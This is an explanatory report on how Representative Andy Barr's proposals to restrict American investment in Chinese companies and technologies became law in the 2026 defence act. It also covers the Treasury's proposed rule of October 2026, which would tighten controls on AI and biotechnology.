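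Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, asked the witnesses to suppose that a Chinese quantum computing company will get its money either from American investors, who carry out four weeks of due diligence and take a board seat, or from a shady Belarusian. All three witnesses said the Americans would be better for the United States. Their answer supports McHenry's view that American investors can learn useful things from inside a Chinese company. It is also in tension with Feddo's support for blocking sanctions, which would force the Americans out but might not stop the Belarusian.

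Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed using both approaches. She said lists alone were not enough because they react to what companies have already done, and each listing requires a long analysis. She would keep the lists and extend the NS-CMIC ban from publicly traded securities to all types of investment. She told the subcommittee that "we can't just say AI" and proposed also prohibiting investment in a few tightly defined technologies, including frontier AI, and requiring notice of some other deals.

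Kilcrease's version would have closed the private-investment gap in the existing list without freezing anyone's property, and her technology rules could have covered the start-up in Schneider's question. But it would have given up what Barr valued most, the pressure on foreign firms. McCaul had already said at the Foreign Affairs hearing that he was not opposed to sanctions and that he and Barr needed a compromise, which they were about to discuss with the House majority leader. Neither H.R. 6349 nor H.R. 760 became law in that Congress.

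## How Barr's proposals became law in the 2026 defence act

By the end of 2024 Barr wanted to name both companies and technologies. The *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a draft dated 16 December, combined blocking sanctions on Chinese defence and surveillance companies with limits on investment in listed technologies. A version of that combination became law a year later, without the blocking sanctions.

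### From a stopgap bill to the defence act

Barr's draft was laid out as the first title of a larger bill. The stopgap spending bill that congressional leaders released the next day contained limits on investment in China. Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill, and the shorter version that Congress passed that week left out the limits.

On 24 December Barr and Moolenaar introduced the COINS Act as a separate bill. John Cornyn and Tim Scott, the incoming chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The Office of Congressman Andy Barr (2024) traced the idea to a report in which the select committee on China recommended tackling sanctions, strategic sectors and public markets together. With ten days left in that Congress, the bill had no real chance of passing.

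Cornyn acted first in the new Congress, introducing his bill on 13 March 2025, according to Steptoe's *Senate Bill Prohibiting US Investments in Covered Chinese Technologies*. It was now called the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart China Act, or FIGHT China Act. U.S. Congress' *FIGHT China Act of 2025* (2025) lists seven Republican sponsors and seven Democratic ones, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren.

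Barr introduced the House version on 21 March with Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, as Ripon Advance's *Barr, Moolenaar, McCaul offer bipartisan FIGHT China Act* reported. McCaul had argued throughout the previous Congress that lists of companies could not keep up with China, so his sponsorship suggests that he and Barr had found the compromise they sought in January 2024. Patrick McHenry, the most determined Republican opponent of sector rules, had retired from Congress.

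The bill then became part of the NDAA for fiscal 2026. DLA Piper's *US Congress finalizes 2026 NDAA, making key changes* (2025) describes the final text of 7 December as a compromise between the House and Senate versions. PLANADVISER's *Trump Signs $900B Defense Bill Limiting Investments in Chinese Tech* reports that the House passed the whole act by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. Trump signed it on 18 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

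Barr's press release that week announced the passage of the FIGHT China Act, but the statute is called the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025. Barr has given no known explanation for the two names. He and Cornyn had promoted the FIGHT China Act all year, so it was natural to use that name in the announcement. The older title may have suited the final text better, because the investment rules cover six countries, not just China.

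### What Barr argued in 2025

On 16 July 2025 Barr made his case at a Financial Services subcommittee hearing that was mostly about CFIUS. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, he cited the select committee's finding that five American venture capital firms had put more than $1.9 billion into AI companies that supported China's military modernisation or human rights abuses, and that at least another $1.2 billion had gone into Chinese semiconductors. He said this was why he had introduced a bill that was both "entity-and sensitive-technologies-based".

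In September 2023 Barr complained that supporters of sector rules had no data or examples. The select committee published its venture capital figures five months later. At the Ripon breakfast in July, Barr attributed his change of mind to the committee's objection that sanctions would miss early-stage companies. He did not say the figures had changed his mind.

Sector rules had also become politically easier for Republicans to support. In February 2025 Trump issued the America First Investment Policy memorandum, which Barr praised at the hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that the administration was reviewing Biden's order to see whether its controls were sufficient. A Republican who backed sector rules in 2025 could say he was writing Trump's policy into law, whereas doing so in 2023 had meant helping Biden.

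Barr's witnesses may have helped him less than he hoped. He asked Brian Reissaus, who had worked on CFIUS in government, whether using both approaches was best. Reissaus replied that Congress first had to decide whether the problem was any investment at all or only "smart money", meaning money that comes with expertise. Barr then asked Jonathan Samford of the Global Business Alliance, which represents the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, how important "red light/green light clarity" was compared with the uncertainty of CFIUS. Samford said CFIUS, with its case-by-case reviews, was also a good framework for outbound investment.

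Other members pointed to the costs of restricting investment. Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, said the existing programme had no published list, so investors had to work out for themselves whether a deal was restricted, while Chinese and Middle Eastern competitors faced no such rules. Reissaus agreed that the programme had not fully accounted for these costs. Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned against restricting investment in fields where the United States is behind, because American investors can bring the technology home.

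### Sanctions the president may impose

The FIGHT China Act, Barr's last House version before the defence act, was milder than H.R. 760 in one respect, and the law is even milder.

| | H.R. 760, as Barr rewrote it in 2023 | FIGHT China Act, March 2025 | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the president impose sanctions? | Yes, after a Treasury finding, unless he waives them | No | No |
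| What sanctions do | Freeze property and bar nearly all dealings | Freeze property and bar nearly all dealings | Bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt |
| Limits by technology | None | China only | Six countries |
| When the powers end | After seven years, or sooner if the emergency ends | When the Commerce Department stops listing China as a foreign adversary | After seven years |

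Under the act's sanctions section, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security*, the president "may" act against a company with Chinese ties that knowingly engaged in significant defence or surveillance operations. This is essentially the test from Barr's 2023 rewrite. The president does not have to act even if he finds that a company meets it, and the law firm Latham & Watkins also reads the sanctions as authorised but not required. By contrast, the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020 requires the president to block the property of people he identifies as responsible for abuses in Xinjiang, unless he issues a waiver. The text therefore does not support the claim in a press release from Barr's office that the measure contains "the strongest sanctions ever passed by Congress on China."

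Barr could have made a better claim about the investment programme. Pillsbury's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* calls the law Congress's most significant step so far on outbound investment controls, and the Congressional Research Service says it is the first law to create a programme specifically for them.

If the chipmaker SMIC met the test for sanctions, Barr's FIGHT China Act would have let the president freeze its property and cut it off from American banks. The new section of the law instead lets him stop an American fund from buying a large private stake in SMIC, which the NS-CMIC list does not do. But a customer in Singapore could still pay SMIC in dollars through New York, and an American toolmaker could still service the machines that Commerce had licensed.

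Congress let the president close the private-investment gap that Emily Kilcrease had identified, but left out the pressure on foreign firms that Barr valued most. The change also resolves Peter Harrell's concern about telephones, because a ban on buying a Chinese carrier's shares doesn't stop anyone from using its network. The president can still impose blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

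Barr had wanted officials to explain each year why they had not fully sanctioned companies such as Hikvision. The law instead requires the president to report each year whether any company on the NS-CMIC list meets the test for the new sanctions. He does not have to explain why he has not sanctioned a company that meets the test. The first report is due by 18 December 2026.

### Investments by technology

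The part of the law with the most practical force writes the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program into statute. Barr resisted this kind of measure in 2023, whereas McCaul had wanted to write sector rules into statute. The *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill Cornyn introduced the day before Trump signed the defence act, sets out the same scheme.

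Here too, Congress let the Treasury decide whether to prohibit Americans, and the foreign companies they control, from knowingly making certain investments in listed technologies. But the Treasury must require notice of covered deals that it does not prohibit.

Congress kept Biden's three fields and added high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. It also extended the rules beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Apart from Cuba and Venezuela, the scope matches that of McCaul's H.R. 6349. The sanctions section, however, applies only to companies with Chinese ties.

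Several provisions address Barr's old complaint about a "yellow light". An investor can ask the Treasury in confidence whether a planned deal would be prohibited, though the answer does not bind the department. The Treasury should choose the least burdensome rule that achieves its purpose, and it has to prove any violation. It may also publish a database of companies that work on the listed technologies. Investors would know to avoid a company in the database, but they could not assume that investing in an unlisted one is allowed, because Congress specified that the database need not be complete.

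The law exempts many kinds of deals. Banks can process payments and underwrite securities. Americans can put small amounts into private funds, or larger amounts if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for a covered deal. Parent companies can send money to their Chinese subsidiaries for work that the rules do not cover. The law also exempts deals completed before it took effect.

### The $6.5 billion in index funds

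Barr's press release cited a finding from a select committee investigation, published in April 2024, that American index funds had steered $6.5 billion of retirement money into 63 blacklisted Chinese companies. The new law does not by itself stop such investment.

Like the Treasury's earlier rule, the law exempts exchange-traded shares and registered funds, so an American index fund can keep buying a Chinese chipmaker's shares unless the company is on the NS-CMIC list. The president could restrict purchases of other companies' shares under the new sanctions power, or the Treasury could add those companies to the list, but neither is required to do so.

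The last part of the law might lead to more companies being added to the NS-CMIC list. By December 2027, and every two years after that, the president must report whether Chinese companies on five other government lists, including the Defense Department's 1260H list and Commerce's Entity List, qualify for it. Companies that qualify are not added automatically. The agencies behind three of the five lists must share the evidence they used. The review responds to Barr's complaint that Washington can blacklist a company without making its shares illegal to buy, and it resembles the review of other lists in his 2023 rewrite.

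The FIGHT China Act seems to have gone further than the enacted section on the NS-CMIC list, which requires only reports. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *H.R.2246 Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act* (2025), the bill would have prohibited Americans from holding the securities of listed Chinese companies.

Chris Iacovella, who runs the American Securities Association and is quoted in Barr's press release, urged the Senate to act against what he called the "passive index loophole", but the text the Senate passed kept the exemption. The Congressional Research Service asks whether such exceptions could let American money help China develop technology with military uses.

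How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. Bauerle Danzman told the July hearing that the Treasury programme deliberately left out passive holdings because China wants the know-how that comes with venture capital and direct investment. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, thought a lack of technology, rather than money, was holding back China's chip industry. If they are right, the $6.5 billion does less harm than the $1.9 billion from venture capital firms. But Barr also worried in 2023 that Americans who own Chinese shares would resist future sanctions, and the law does little to address that.

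Barr also said the law would make Trump's investment policy "permanent". It expires in December 2032 unless Congress renews it.

### The Treasury's proposed rule

HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the law did not immediately change the programme. Investors still follow the rule that took effect in January 2025. The Treasury has answered more than 50 frequently asked questions about it and opened an online portal for notices. It received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, or about five a month, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This fits CSIS's prediction that the rules would catch few transactions, but the count does not show how many deals investors abandoned.

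The programme may soon have more staff and money. Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years but still has to appropriate it. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with CFIUS's budget of about $45 million in fiscal 2025.

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule that is much stricter on AI. It would drop the computing thresholds and prohibit investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, for which the proposal's term is "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, which makes it hard to identify the advanced models with any single threshold. The definition would also cover software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

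Under the proposal, an American fund could no longer invest in the Shanghai company whose model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At present, the fund only has to report that deal. Even a private Chinese hotel chain that built its own customer-service chatbot might be off limits. The proposal would remove much of the ambiguity that Barr complained about, but it would do so by banning investment in harmless companies as well. Barr had asked for investment in benign technology to be clearly allowed, and the proposal would allow almost none in Chinese AI developers.

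Another change, closer to Barr's original idea, would prohibit a deal that normally requires only notice if the company is on the 1260H list or a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. An investor could settle some cases by checking whether the company is listed. A 1260H listing would still not stop a private investment in a company that does no work in the covered technologies.

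The Treasury also wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to avoid the rules by moving abroad. According to Rhodium, officials struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, in the Chinese AI start-up Manus after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. Under the proposal, the Treasury would consider where a company does its main business, regardless of its formal headquarters, and whether a Chinese person can direct its management.

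The Treasury used its power under the law to add biotechnology, which neither Biden's order nor the statute had listed. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) says the prohibitions would cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels, and makers of brain-computer interfaces. Moolenaar called the addition a victory for the coalition that passed the COINS Act, in a statement on the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) page. Rhodium reports a concern that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese discoveries while European rivals could keep investing. American business groups have made a similar argument about the programme as a whole, although some support its narrow approach.

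Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that publicly traded shares would remain exempt. They quote Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who welcomed the proposal because capital can speed up military technology as technology transfers can. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expected investors to need more substantial compliance programmes.

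The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December 2026. The law gives the Treasury 450 days from enactment to issue its regulations, so the deadline is 13 March 2027. The final rule will specify when it takes effect, and the Treasury could still narrow the ban on AI investment before then. Barr has made no known statement on the proposal.
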